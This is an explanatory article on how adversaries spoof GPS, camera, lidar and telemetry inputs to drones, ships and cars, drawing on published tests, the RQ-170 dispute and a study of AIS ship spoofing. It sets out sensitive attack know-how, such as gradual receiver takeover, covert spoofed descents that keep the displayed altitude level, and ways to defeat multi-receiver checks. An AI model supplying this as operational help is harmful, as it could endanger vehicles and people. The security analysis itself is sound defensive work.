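# Sensor spoofing and false feedback from compromised autonomous systems

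## How an autonomous vehicle senses, decides and reports

An autonomous vehicle steers using its sensor measurements. Drones, ships, cars, aircraft and mobile robots can all work this way, and many still have an operator, a person who supervises or pilots the vehicle and can override it. Often the operator cannot see the vehicle and relies on telemetry, which is the position, status and sensor data that the vehicle transmits. The vehicle therefore depends on its sensors and the operator on the telemetry, and an adversary can falsify either.

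Sensor spoofing means giving a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. False feedback is a false report to the operator, typically from a compromised vehicle, meaning one whose software, hardware or data link an adversary partly controls. Both can produce the same picture on the operator's screen, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data normally travels.

### The loop

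A small four-rotor drone might photograph a line of electricity pylons while its operator watches a map and live video from several kilometres away. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual equipment. A receiver for GPS, one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), supplies position and velocity. Gyroscopes and accelerometers, packaged together as an inertial measurement unit, supply rotation and acceleration. One radio link carries commands up to the drone, and telemetry and video come down on the same link or a neighbouring channel. According to the survey, most small drones have GPS as their only navigation source for following a route, staying inside a permitted area and returning home.

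*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane et al., 2025) traces the path from sensors to motors through the code of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million vehicles. The software first combines the sensor readings (sensor fusion) into a state estimate, which gives the drone's position, speed and attitude (its orientation in the air). A controller then subtracts the estimate from the target. If the next pylon is 40 metres further on, the controller turns those 40 metres into a desired velocity, the velocity into an acceleration, the acceleration into a lean angle, and the lean angle into thrust at each motor. The sensors then measure the drone's new state, and the cycle repeats. The position stage runs 10 to 50 times a second, the estimator 100 to 400 times, and the innermost stages up to 800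 times.

No person can follow all of a vehicle's sensing and decisions as they happen, so the operator gets a summary. ArduPilot transmits it in a message format called MAVLink, which has separate messages for two kinds of position. One carries what XMAVLink's *Common.Message.GlobalPositionInt* describes as the filtered position, for example GPS fused with accelerometers. A map that plots this position is showing a calculated result. The other carries the raw GPS reading, which xmavlink_util's *Common.Message.GpsRawInt* warns is not the system's position estimate. MAVLink also defines a heartbeat message, which shows that a system is present and responding, but not that its reported position is right.

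The operator closes an outer control loop by watching the display and deciding whether to intervene. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, treats both software and people as controllers that act using a model of what they control, and that model can be wrong. The onboard automation is both controller and controlled, since it controls the motors and the crew controls it.

### Measurement, prediction and correction

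A little notation makes the attacks easier to state. Write *x* for the vehicle's true state, meaning its actual position, speed and attitude as a list of numbers. No sensor delivers *x* itself. A sensor delivers a measurement

*y* = *Cx* + noise

where *C* picks out the part of the state to which that sensor responds. For a GPS receiver that is position and velocity, and attitude drops out. The notation comes from Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, who were writing about industrial control in general and tested their ideas on four connected water tanks. An adversary who falsifies the measurement adds something to it, so that the software receives *y* + *a* in place of *y*. The state estimate gets a hat, *x̂*, to keep it distinct from the truth.

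ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot, both compute *x̂* with a form of Kalman filter. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains the steps for an early version of its filter, which later versions have replaced but still build on. The filter adds up rotations and accelerations from the inertial unit to predict the drone's current position. Without correction, small errors in this prediction accumulate into large ones within a few seconds. When a GPS reading arrives, the filter calculates the difference between the reading and the prediction, which engineers call the innovation, and moves the estimate by a fraction of that difference. The fraction is larger when the prediction's estimated error is large compared with that of the GPS.

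In an invented example, the filter predicts that the drone is 100 metres north of its starting point, and the GPS reading is 104 metres. The innovation is 4 metres. If the filter corrects its prediction by a quarter of the innovation, the new estimate is 101 metres. If an adversary adds 8 metres to the reading, the filter receives 112, the innovation is 12, and the estimate becomes 103, which is 2 metres further north than without the attack. That shift is the fraction times the false part of the reading, which Konapalli and colleagues write as *Ka*, where *K* is the fraction and *a* is the false part.

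The error grows beyond two metres because the filter repeats the step at every reading and starts each prediction from the estimate it has already shifted. If the fraction stays at a quarter and the adversary keeps adding the same 8 metres, the attack has shifted the estimate by about 7.5 metres after ten readings. Meanwhile, the part of the innovation caused by the attack shrinks from 8 metres to about half a metre. Automatic checks can miss a patient attacker largely because this sign of the attack fades as the error in the estimate grows.

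According to ArduPilot, the filter uses known correlations between errors to correct velocity, angles and gyroscope drift from a GPS position, as well as correcting the position estimate itself. A false GPS position can therefore disturb all of these estimates.

### Three positions that normally agree

On an ordinary flight, the drone's actual position, the position its software computes, and the position the operator thinks it is in normally agree to within the error of the instruments. PX4 lists 0.8 metres as a typical horizontal figure for a standard satellite receiver. The computed position is commonly called the vehicle's belief, which here means only a set of numbers in memory. An attack makes these positions differ, and which ones differ depends on where the false data enters.

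| Situation | Truth and vehicle's belief | Vehicle's belief and operator's belief | Truth and operator's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | agree | agree | agree |
| Spoofed sensor | differ | agree | differ |
| Falsified telemetry | agree | differ | differ |
| Both at once | differ | differ | differ |

A spoofed sensor can cause a drone to fly to the wrong place and report that it is in the right one. Suppose the drone has orders to hover beside a pylon, and false signals have shifted its position estimate 8 metres north. The controller calculates an 8-metre error and flies the drone south until the estimate matches the target. The drone is now 8 metres south of where it should be, but the operator's map shows it in the assigned position. The telemetry faithfully transmits what the software computed, so comparing the display with the drone's own record of its position will not reveal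 the error. To find it, someone has to look at the drone itself or at evidence the false signal did not affect.

If an adversary falsifies a drone's telemetry but leaves its sensors intact, the drone flies correctly, at least until the operator responds to the false data. An operator who sees a false drift to the west and steers east to correct it pushes the drone off its route. The drone's own estimate of its movement stays accurate throughout, so in this case its internal record would reveal the falsification if the operator could read it through a channel the adversary does not control.

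The last row does not apply if an adversary spoofs a sensor but uses access to telemetry only to suppress warnings, leaving the reported position unaltered. The vehicle and operator then have the same wrong position, and the operator does not receive the alarm that might have prompted a check.

### Jamming, spoofing, replay and faults

Several different things can go wrong with a measurement, and they leave different traces.

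Jamming covers a signal with noise, so the receiver loses it. In the notation, *y* stops arriving. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) similarly distinguishes a jammer, which overpowers the GPS signal, from a spoofer, which supplies a false one. Jamming is usually noticeable because the position fix disappears. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) left jamming out of *SoK*, a review of 71 papers on sensor spoofing, for that reason and because blocking a sensor gives an adversary much less control than choosing its readings.

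In a spoofing attack, measurements still arrive and may look normal, but each is *y* + *a*, the original measurement *y* plus the attacker's change *a*. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) notes that the false signal can be fabricated or copied from a genuine one.

In a replay attack, an adversary records genuine data and sends it again later. Replaying data to a sensor is a kind of spoofing, and replaying it over the data link is a way to falsify telemetry. For example, an operator using a drone to inspect pylons might be watching video of a clean pass that the drone flew an hour ago. Every frame is authentic, so a check that verifies only the data's source will accept it. The check must also verify when the data was created.

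A fault is an unintentional error, such as a compass misreading because it sits too close to a power cable, or an accelerometer drifting as it warms up. A fault and an attack can produce the same reading at a given moment, in which case it is impossible to tell from that reading alone which one caused it.

### Why protection against faults does not cover an adversary

Engineers usually make machines survive faults by duplicating parts, which works when the parts are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a drone has two satellite receivers, and each gives a bad position on one flight in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both will be bad together on about one flight in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to spoofing, because the two antennas sit a short distance apart and one false signal can reach both. The second receiver may therefore add almost no protection against a spoofer.

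A vehicle with duplicate sensors may not compare their readings. When a vehicle carries two satellite receivers, PX4 uses one at a time and switches to the other if the first stops sending data or its fix degrades. This works well when a receiver breaks, but a spoofed receiver keeps sending data and may still report a good fix, so spoofing may not trigger the switch.

Unlike a random fault, an adversary can also wait for the moment when the checks are weakest. PX4 cannot automatically detect false satellite data while the vehicle starts up, because it has nothing yet to compare the data with. According to its documentation, PX4 relies on the operator to notice a wrong position on the map. Its default setting is also designed for GNSS that is generally reliable. If the filter has gone too long without using satellite readings and has no other source of position, it resets itself to the satellite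 position. This corrects the filter's estimate if it has drifted, but if the signal is forged, the filter adopts the false position.

Teixeira and colleagues model a fault as an unknown signal, and an attack as a function of what the adversary knows about the system and has observed of its data so far. The size and timing of the error in an attack can therefore depend on the check that is supposed to catch it. For this reason, testing a detector against random faults, however many, does not measure its miss rate against attacks (the share of real attacks that it judges harmless).

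Adversaries can exploit a vehicle's fault handling. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (Behzadan, 2017) gives the example of a drone that hovers whenever it loses its link. An adversary who jams the link keeps the drone in place, which makes it easier to capture or shoot down. Xu and colleagues describe a related attack, in which a false position inside a no-fly zone makes a drone land.

An autonomous vehicle may also go wrong when none of its parts is broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that was lost even though its hardware and software each worked as designed, because of how they interacted. Similarly, a spoofed drone's receiver can decode the signal it gets, its filter can weigh that signal properly, and its controller can fly accurately to the wrong place. A safety analysis that considers how each component might fail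 can miss the whole event.

Some safety rules explicitly exclude deliberate acts. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a rule the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed for airliners, counts icing, lightning, bird strikes and the condition of navigation services as external events, but the term "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". This is one definition in one rule, so it is weak evidence of how seriously aviation takes security. The exclusion is also reasonable, since nobody has a failure rate for sabotage.

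Fault detection is still useful despite these limits. Teixeira and colleagues build their own attack detector from fault-diagnosis methods, and PX4 offers a stricter setting that rejects satellite data when it strays too far from the estimate. Such checks should stop clumsy attacks, and many attackers may be clumsy. But the checks cannot provide the assurance against attacks that independence provides against accidents.

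### What an attacker needs

An attacker can spoof a sensor from outside without access to the vehicle, but must be somewhere the false signal can reach the sensor. Xu and colleagues sorted the techniques in their review by whether the attacker had to come within five metres. Only attacks on ultrasonic sensors, the short-range kind that cars use for parking, required this.

Subtle attacks require much more knowledge of the target system than crude ones. In Teixeira and colleagues' classification, a replay attack requires no understanding of the system, only the ability to record data and play it back, while a covert attack requires full knowledge of the vehicle's physics, controller and detector. Some of this knowledge is public for open-source autopilots. Konapalli and colleagues worked out their model of ArduPilot by reading and running its code.

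An adversary needs access to the link or the software to falsify telemetry directly. Sharifi and colleagues describe attackers who place themselves between the drone and the ground station and alter commands or telemetry in transit. MAVLink does little to prevent this by default. It has no encryption, and Konapalli and colleagues report that the newer version's signatures, which would let a receiver verify the sender, are optional and often switched off. An adversary with access to only the link can change what the operator sees and which commands the drone receives, while the onboard estimate remains sound.

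Rewriting the vehicle's software is the hardest of these attacks to carry out and gives the attacker the most control. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* equates it with complete control. The same computer produces the state estimate and composes the telemetry, so whoever controls it can steer the vehicle using its true position while reporting any other position.

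## False satellite-navigation signals

False satellite signals enter at the start of the chain, so a drone's filter, controller and telemetry all work from them.

### Position from arrival times

Every navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data on its orbit and clock. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming signal, which shows when the signal arrived. The travel time multiplied by the speed of light is the distance to the satellite. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds makes the distance wrong by about 3 metres.

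With a perfect clock, a receiver could find its position from three satellites. Ordinary receivers have much cheaper clocks, and one that runs a microsecond ahead makes every satellite appear 300 metres too far away. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite to find it. Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS-WASP*, write the measured distance to satellite *j* as

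*ρⱼ* = ‖*P* − *Sⱼ*‖ + *c* · *δt*

where *P* is the receiver's position, *Sⱼ* the satellite's, *c* the speed of light and *δt* the clock error. Four such equations give the three coordinates of *P* and the clock error, so the receiver gets accurate time as well as position.

The clock term is the same in all four equations, so an attacker who delays every signal equally changes the receiver's time but not its position. To change the position, the attacker must delay some signals more than others. One transmitter can do this by sending imitations of all the satellites' signals together, with different delays. The differences between the delays stay the same everywhere the combined signal reaches, so every receiver in range calculates the same false position, even if the receivers are hundreds of metres apart.

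Kumar, Kasbekar and Maity (2022), in *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers*, give three reasons why civilian GPS is easy to imitate: its specification is public, the signals on its main civilian frequency carry no authentication, and they are very weak when they arrive. A forger can work from the same specification that manufacturers use to build receivers. The satellites are around 20,000 kilometres up (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*), so a nearby transmitter needs little power to produce a stronger signal. Military GPS signals are encrypted, and Europe's Galileo system now authenticates its civilian navigation data, though an attacker can get round that authentication by retransmitting genuine signals.

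### Taking over a receiver

In an abrupt takeover, the attacker jams the real signals or overpowers them with false ones, without trying to match them. The receiver loses the real signals and locks on to the stronger false ones when it searches again. This leaves traces. The fix disappears for a while, the received power rises, and the position and time can jump when the fix returns. In one of Kumar and colleagues' indoor tests, a phone with no real satellite signals to lose took 38 seconds to calculate a position from the false ones. The phone was near Madurai in southern India, but the calculated position was in a lake in Mumbai, about 1,200 kilometres away. A simple check on how far a vehicle can travel in a minute would catch a jump of that size.

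In a gradual takeover, the attacker first sends false signals that match the real ones at the target's antenna to within a few metres, at a power too low to have any effect. The attacker then raises the power until the receiver follows the false signals, and slowly changes their timing. The receiver can keep its fix throughout, with no jump in its reported position. A gradual takeover is much harder than an abrupt one, because the attacker must know where the target's antenna is to within a few metres and needs clocks accurate to about 10 nanoseconds, the time a signal takes to travel 3 metres.

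A gradual takeover leaves fainter physical traces. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) explain in *Drone Hack* that an attacker can hardly cancel the real signals, so the receiver picks up both sets, which distorts the match between the code and the incoming signal. Reflections from buildings and the ground also distort it, and the two causes are hard to tell apart on a moving vehicle. The attacker can remove the distortion by burying the real signals under noise, but a simple power meter in the receiver would register the noise. The meter is not adequate alone either, because it typically misses false signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. Checking for distortion and measuring power together make it much harder for the attacker to choose a power level that escapes detection. *Drones in Distress* (2019) defines a covert attack partly as one that evades such checks, including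 the one on the level of jamming.

Another weakness of an attack from one transmitter is that all its signals arrive from the same direction, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky. Most methods of measuring direction need extra antennas, which add cost and weight. According to *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, market pressure to cut both has often led drone makers to neglect security.

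Retransmission is a form of replay in which the attacker records genuine satellite signals or relays them from somewhere else. If the attacker picks up the signals with one antenna and sends them on unaltered, the target calculates the position of that antenna. Its time also falls behind by the length of the delay, but the receiver treats a delay common to all signals as its own clock error. Any independent clock can easily expose a recording from yesterday, but a relay that adds a few microseconds might show up only as a sudden change in the clock error. Tibaldo and colleagues describe a more refined version, in which the attacker chooses the false position by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount.

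### A drone that falls while reporting level flight

The drone beside the pylon stopped 8 metres from its assigned position because the error in its measurement stayed constant. The drone would continue to move if the error kept growing.

Suppose a drone has orders to hold an altitude of 50 metres and takes its altitude from satellite signals. An attacker adds a false climb of 1 metre per second to the drone's real motion. When the measured altitude starts to rise, the controller begins a descent, which settles at 1 metre per second because at that speed the real descent cancels the false climb. If *h* is the real altitude and *t* the time in seconds since the attack began, the receiver reports *h* + *t*. The controller holds that sum at 50, so

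*h* = 50 − *t*

The drone is at 30 metres after 20 seconds and hits the ground after 50 seconds, while the operator's display shows about 50 metres throughout.

The displayed altitude can still differ slightly from the planned 50 metres. If a simple controller orders 1 metre per second of descent for every metre of excess altitude, the display has to read 51 metres for the aircraft to keep descending at 1 metre per second. That extra metre is a very small sign of a crash in progress, and a controller that also corrects for persistent errors would remove it. Operators normally look for a gap between planned and reported altitude, so the better the controller closes that gap, the less evidence of the descent they can see on the display.

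Other evidence of the fall includes rising air pressure and the ground growing larger in the camera image. The accelerometers are less helpful, because they register the start of the descent but read the same in a steady descent as in a hover.

The deception works only if the false signals keep up with the drone's real motion. If the attacker instead transmits a fixed script, such as a climb from 50 metres at 1 metre per second, the receiver reports that climb whatever the drone does. The controller orders a descent, but the reading keeps rising, so the controller orders a faster and faster descent. After five seconds the operator sees a reading of 55 metres and rising. The descent may well crash the drone, but anyone watching the display can see that something is wrong. To keep the reported altitude level, the attacker must continually measure the drone's real altitude and adjust the signals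 to match.

### What tests on drones achieved

Shepard and colleagues brought down a drone with false satellite-navigation signals on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in tests to which the US Department of Homeland Security had invited them. The target was the University of Texas's Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about 1.5 metres long, as sold by the manufacturer. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. The team aligned the false signals with the real ones to within metres, and the drone's receiver immediately followed the false ones. They then made the signals indicate a false velocity, and the drone moved in the opposite direction to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, they forced it downward.

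The Hornet Mini descended even though it did not use GPS altitude and measured height directly only with an altimeter. Its Kalman filter used vertical velocity from GPS to predict the next altitude, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. A false climb rate therefore entered through the prediction, and the filter gave it enough weight to push the drone down despite the independent sensor. Anyone assessing a vehicle's protection needs to know how its filter uses each measurement as well as which sensors it carries.

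The team claimed only short-term control in three dimensions. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone drifting out of control, because a spoofer who captures the receiver breaks the autopilot's feedback loop and has to replace it. According to Shepard and colleagues, to do this the spoofer must know the drone's true position in real time to within metres, model how its controller responds, and estimate where it is trying to go. They considered it easy to crash a drone but difficult to steer one precisely. The team also owned the target, which hovered in a known place and had no defences. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes a takeover of "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014), a later journal paper by Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, covers the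 subject at greater length.

Many later experiments also used favourable conditions. Kumar and colleagues list seven successful attacks on commercial drones published between 2018 and 2020. Four took place indoors or in a laboratory, and the other three targeted drones that were hovering, loitering or on the ground. These attacks are good evidence that drone receivers accept false signals, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can take over a drone in fast flight and direct it somewhere.

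In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to control a drone's speed and direction without causing a crash. They built a signal generator whose output a person could change in real time, and tested it on popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. They took into account that a commercial drone's software also uses cameras and other navigation aids. The drones remained vulnerable to spoofing, but complete control required careful adjustment of the signals in real time. This supports the Texas team's experience with drones from a different decade. However, an attack is easier in a chamber because the attacker doesn't have to track a distant target in wind.

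By contrast, Kumar and colleagues tested a DJI Mavic 2 Pro in the same year and concluded that DJI had fixed the drone's own vulnerability to false signals, which many papers up to late 2020 had demonstrated. The phone attached to the drone's controller still accepted the signals. The team inferred the fix from the drone's behaviour and did not examine its software. They had also prepared their signals in advance from satellite data published hours late, whereas Sathaye and colleagues generated theirs in real time. A manufacturer could plausibly have blocked the cruder attack but not the more careful one, which would reconcile the two results, but neither experiment tested this.

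The need for skill and money has limited these attacks, though less than it once did. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a precisely aligned spoofer with a year's work, and said that much simpler equipment would be enough to confuse a commercial drone. Kumar and colleagues report that open-source software has since made the simpler attack even easier.

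### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

The best-known alleged case of drone capture by spoofing is still disputed. In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170, a US surveillance drone that had disappeared over the country. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran jammed the drone's communication links, which made it fly home on autopilot, and then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan.

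Shepard and colleagues call the claim "highly questionable". The drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to forge. Some experts have suggested that Iran might have jammed those signals and spoofed the civilian ones, if the drone's software was set to fall back on civilian GPS. The explanation depends on that setting, and neither the engineer's account nor the drone's condition is enough to confirm it. The drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage, which would fit an automatic landing on the wrong ground, but also a rough landing for some other reason.

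The White Sands test bears on only part of Iran's account. It showed that an attacker could commandeer a drone that relied on civilian GPS, and the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called it the first unequivocal demonstration of its kind. The same release presented the Iranian episode as underscoring the fear of such attacks, not as proof of one. The method Iran described would in one respect have been easier than precise steering, because the drone's own landing routine would have controlled the descent, but the receiver would still have had to accept the false signals.

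### Spoofing several receivers consistently

A large vehicle can guard against false signals from a single transmitter by carrying receivers at known distances from each other. Suppose a ship has two receivers 50 metres apart, each with an error of up to 5 metres. Their reported positions are normally 40 to 60 metres apart. When one transmitter sends false signals to both, they calculate the same position and the distance falls to roughly zero. Tibaldo and colleagues set out to remove this easily detected difference.

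Their design uses at least four transmitters, each on its own drone and each imitating one satellite. Each drone stays on the straight line between its satellite and a chosen reference point on the ground, and delays its signal so that it reaches that point exactly when the satellite's would. A receiver away from the reference point gets each signal slightly earlier or later depending on its position, as it would from real satellites. Two receivers in different places therefore calculate false positions that are roughly the right distance apart and off by roughly the same amount.

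This also means the attacker does not have to track vehicles inside the target area. If a vehicle there moves 10 metres north, its false position also moves about 10 metres north. A check that compares satellite positions with the vehicle's inertial sensors may therefore not detect the false signals. The paper suggests that an attacker could use the same property to divert a whole swarm in formation.

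The imitation is exact only at the reference point. Elsewhere, the signal's supposed path from the satellite to the receiver bends at the transmitter, which makes it longer than a straight path. If the transmitter is 5 kilometres from the reference point, a receiver 100 metres to the side measures a distance about 1 metre too long. At 500 metres the excess is about 25 metres, and at 1,000 metres about 99. The resulting position error is often much smaller, because the receiver attributes the part of the excess shared by all the satellites to an error in its own clock. In tests on commercial receivers, the average position error stayed within about 10.5 metres up to 750 metres from the reference point.

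Errors at neighbouring points are similar, so they largely cancel when a defender compares two receivers. At 1,000 metres from the reference point, the measured separation between two receivers about 10 metres apart was off by 0.97 metres on average, which is well within the instruments' ordinary noise.

Tibaldo and colleagues also simulated a defence designed against their own attack, with four receivers in a square, 100 metres apart. They set the detector's threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below half a percent, and left out sources of noise that would have helped the attacker. With a receiver noise of 1 metre, the attack still succeeded across an area of more than one square kilometre. With noise of 0.3 metres, the area shrank to about a quarter of a square kilometre. Averaging the readings over one second lowered the miss rate, because it reduces random noise but not the attack's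 built-in error. However, averaging also adds a delay, which they think may already be unacceptable for a fast vehicle.

In this study, the team tested receivers on the bench and did not attack a vehicle. Regulations forbid transmitting false signals, so they fed the signals to the receivers by cable and simulated the effect of distance. They also did not fly the transmitters, which would require holding several drones in position in the wind, with clocks that agree to within tens of nanoseconds. Even on the bench, ambient temperature affected the clocks enough to make testing difficult on a warm summer day. In one comparison, the average error rose from about 2 metres to 49 when the clocks were out of step. A vehicle's reported position also jumps when it enters or leaves the affected area, unless the attacker moves the area along with it. The study makes it unsafe to treat agreement between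 nearby receivers as proof of genuine signals, but it gives little idea of how soon anyone could use the method in the field.

### How common false signals are

Most of the people who encounter spoofed signals are on aircraft and ships near conflicts. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* cites an estimate by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that GPS spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 percent, to six times its earlier level, between January and August 2024, affecting hundreds of flights. Gaur gives neither the starting number nor UNIDIR's counting method, so the figure supports little beyond a steep increase during those months. It is also two years old. For early 2026, Gaur reports the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record, during the crisis in the Middle East, but gives no count of spoofing.

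Far more detail is available about the spoofing of ships, because they broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). These positions come from the ship's satellite receiver, so when a false signal captures the receiver, the ship broadcasts a false position. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for spoofing in the AIS records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. The paper came out on 29 September 2026 and is due to appear at a security conference in 2027, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

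The method resembles the innovation check in a drone's filter, but is applied from outside the ship. A Kalman filter predicts each ship's position, assuming that ships rarely change speed or course quickly. Raymaker and colleagues flagged a report if it was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They counted an episode when at least 70 percent of the reports in half an hour were flagged. They then looked for places where several ships showed related errors at the same time, which would suggest a regional false signal rather than a faulty receiver on one ship.

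The team found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, under 1 percent of the total, and 31 zones where the anomalies persisted. They consider the evidence for spoofing strong in 22 of these zones. Outside reports or known conflicts supported the finding in 13 of the 22. The other 9 rest on the pattern alone, such as ships of different flags and types jumping in the same directions together. To test for false alarms, the team ran the method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of vessels in the typical port, so heavy ship traffic is unlikely to explain the zones.

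The number of ships affected in each zone depends heavily on the threshold for counting a ship as affected. The lower counts below use the half-hour rule, and the higher ones include any ship with at least one implausible report.

| Where | Ships affected | What the false tracks looked like | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 to 2,297 | Circles, and jumps of up to hundreds of kilometres | Electronic warfare |
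| Gaza coast and Red Sea | 58 to 1,002 | Ships at an airport in Jordan; straight lines near Port Sudan | Air defence near Gaza; unknown near Port Sudan |
| Gulf of Mexico, 31 December 2024 | 13 to 1,196 | Jumps north–south and east–west at the same moment | Possibly US military testing |
| Sanctioned ships | 16 to 215 | False positions on one ship at a time | Ships falsifying their own reports |

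Ships off Gaza repeatedly appeared at Queen Alia International Airport, all at nearly the same spot, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. Any crew would recognise a position at an inland airport as wrong, so it is a poor way to deceive a ship. Raymaker and colleagues think the signals were probably meant to disrupt drones or other aerial threats, and that the ships were within range. In the Black Sea, false signals repeatedly made the cruise ship *Astoria Grande* appear to circle off Sochi, which also looks like a side effect of military interference. These explanations are inferred from the location, timing and shape of the false tracks. AIS data contain the position a receiver calculated but not the signal itself, so they cannot identify the transmitter or its operator.

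The purpose of the spoofing near Port Sudan is less clear. In January 2025, the reported positions of ships there jumped to a straight false track along one latitude. The same latitude, to the fifth decimal place of a degree, appeared in May in the records of the *MSC Antonia*, a container ship that later ran aground. A hundred-thousandth of a degree of latitude is about a metre, so a single source operating for months is much more likely than coincidence. The study also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war.

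Raymaker and colleagues describe their totals as a lower bound, because the method misses errors under 5 kilometres and episodes shorter than half an hour. It also discards anything that affects only one ship, so an attack that slowly led a single vessel off course would not appear in their totals. Neither the UNIDIR estimate nor the ship study counts attacks on drones. The public evidence for those attacks consists mainly of experiments and a few disputed incidents.

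Some sanctioned ships deliberately falsify their own positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, broadcast inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normally. A ship that switches off AIS attracts the attention of insurers and ports, so broadcasting a false position is safer for its owners than broadcasting none. The deception worked only on people tracking the tanker from a distance, because people in the port could see it. Raymaker and colleagues define self-spoofing as falsifying AIS messages while the receiver on board works correctly, so the ship's true position is still available on board.

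## False input to cameras, lidar, radar and motion sensors

Most sensors other than satellite receivers measure the vehicle's surroundings or its own motion. A drone can hold its position by watching the ground with a camera, and a self-driving car finds other traffic with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An adversary can falsify these readings by changing the scene, sending the sensor a false signal, disturbing its electronics, or exploiting the learned model that interprets its output.

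### Patterns and mirrors in the scene

A downward-facing camera can measure a drone's speed by optical flow. The software compares successive images, finds the angle by which patterns on the ground have shifted, and multiplies it by the drone's height to get the distance travelled. The calculation is right only if the ground is still.

Suppose a drone is hovering indoors and someone projects a pattern on the floor below it, then slides the pattern north at half a metre per second. The software calculates that the drone is drifting south, so the controller flies it north. The image stops moving once the drone travels at the same speed as the pattern. The drone then follows the pattern across the room while its software estimates its speed as zero.

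Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, attacked a widely used optical-flow method in simulation and then on two consumer drones. They also proposed a defence based on RANSAC, an algorithm that repeatedly picks a few tracked points at random, calculates the motion they imply and counts how many other points fit that motion. It then keeps the motion that fits the most points. RANSAC should therefore reject a false pattern that covers a third of the image, but it can follow one that fills most of the image. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, consider drones most exposed to projected light at low altitude or indoors. A low camera views only a small patch of ground, which a pattern can more easily fill.

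A mirror can create false lidar data without any transmitter, because lidar calculates positions as if light travelled out and back in a straight line. If the mirror reflects a pulse on to a wall at the side, the lidar records a point straight ahead, at a distance equal to the full length of the bent path. If the mirror sends the pulse into open sky, nothing comes back and the lidar records no points for the object behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes both effects as repeatable attacks and warns that a false object could make a vehicle brake hard.

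### False echoes

A lidar calculates the distance to a surface as

*d* = *ct* / 2

where *t* is the time between firing a pulse and receiving its echo, and *c* is the speed of light. A return that arrives 100 nanoseconds early makes the surface appear 15 metres too close. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), the receiver cannot distinguish a genuine echo from any other light that arrives while it is waiting for one.

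To create a false object, an attacker must know where the lidar is pointing at each moment, because the lidar assigns every return to that direction. Early lidars fired in a fixed order, so attackers could predict the direction. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) traces the growth of attacks that inject false points, from a few hundred points to about 7,000, enough to replace 99 percent of the points across an 83-degree field of view.

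Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so false points scatter instead of forming an object. Some also fingerprint their pulses, apparently by sending them in pairs with a random gap and rejecting returns with the wrong gap. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars interfering with each other, according to *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025).

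These features work much better against false objects than against attacks that hide real ones. An attacker can hide a pedestrian by flooding the receiver with so many pulses that the real echoes disappear among returns at random distances. Random timing does not prevent this because the attacker does not need to predict anything. Fingerprinting helps, but a dense enough flood can match the right gap by chance. In Sato and colleagues' model, the chance of a match is the lidar's tolerance for error in the gap divided by the spacing of the false pulses, capped at 1. If the false pulses are ten times further apart than the tolerance, about one attempt in ten succeeds.

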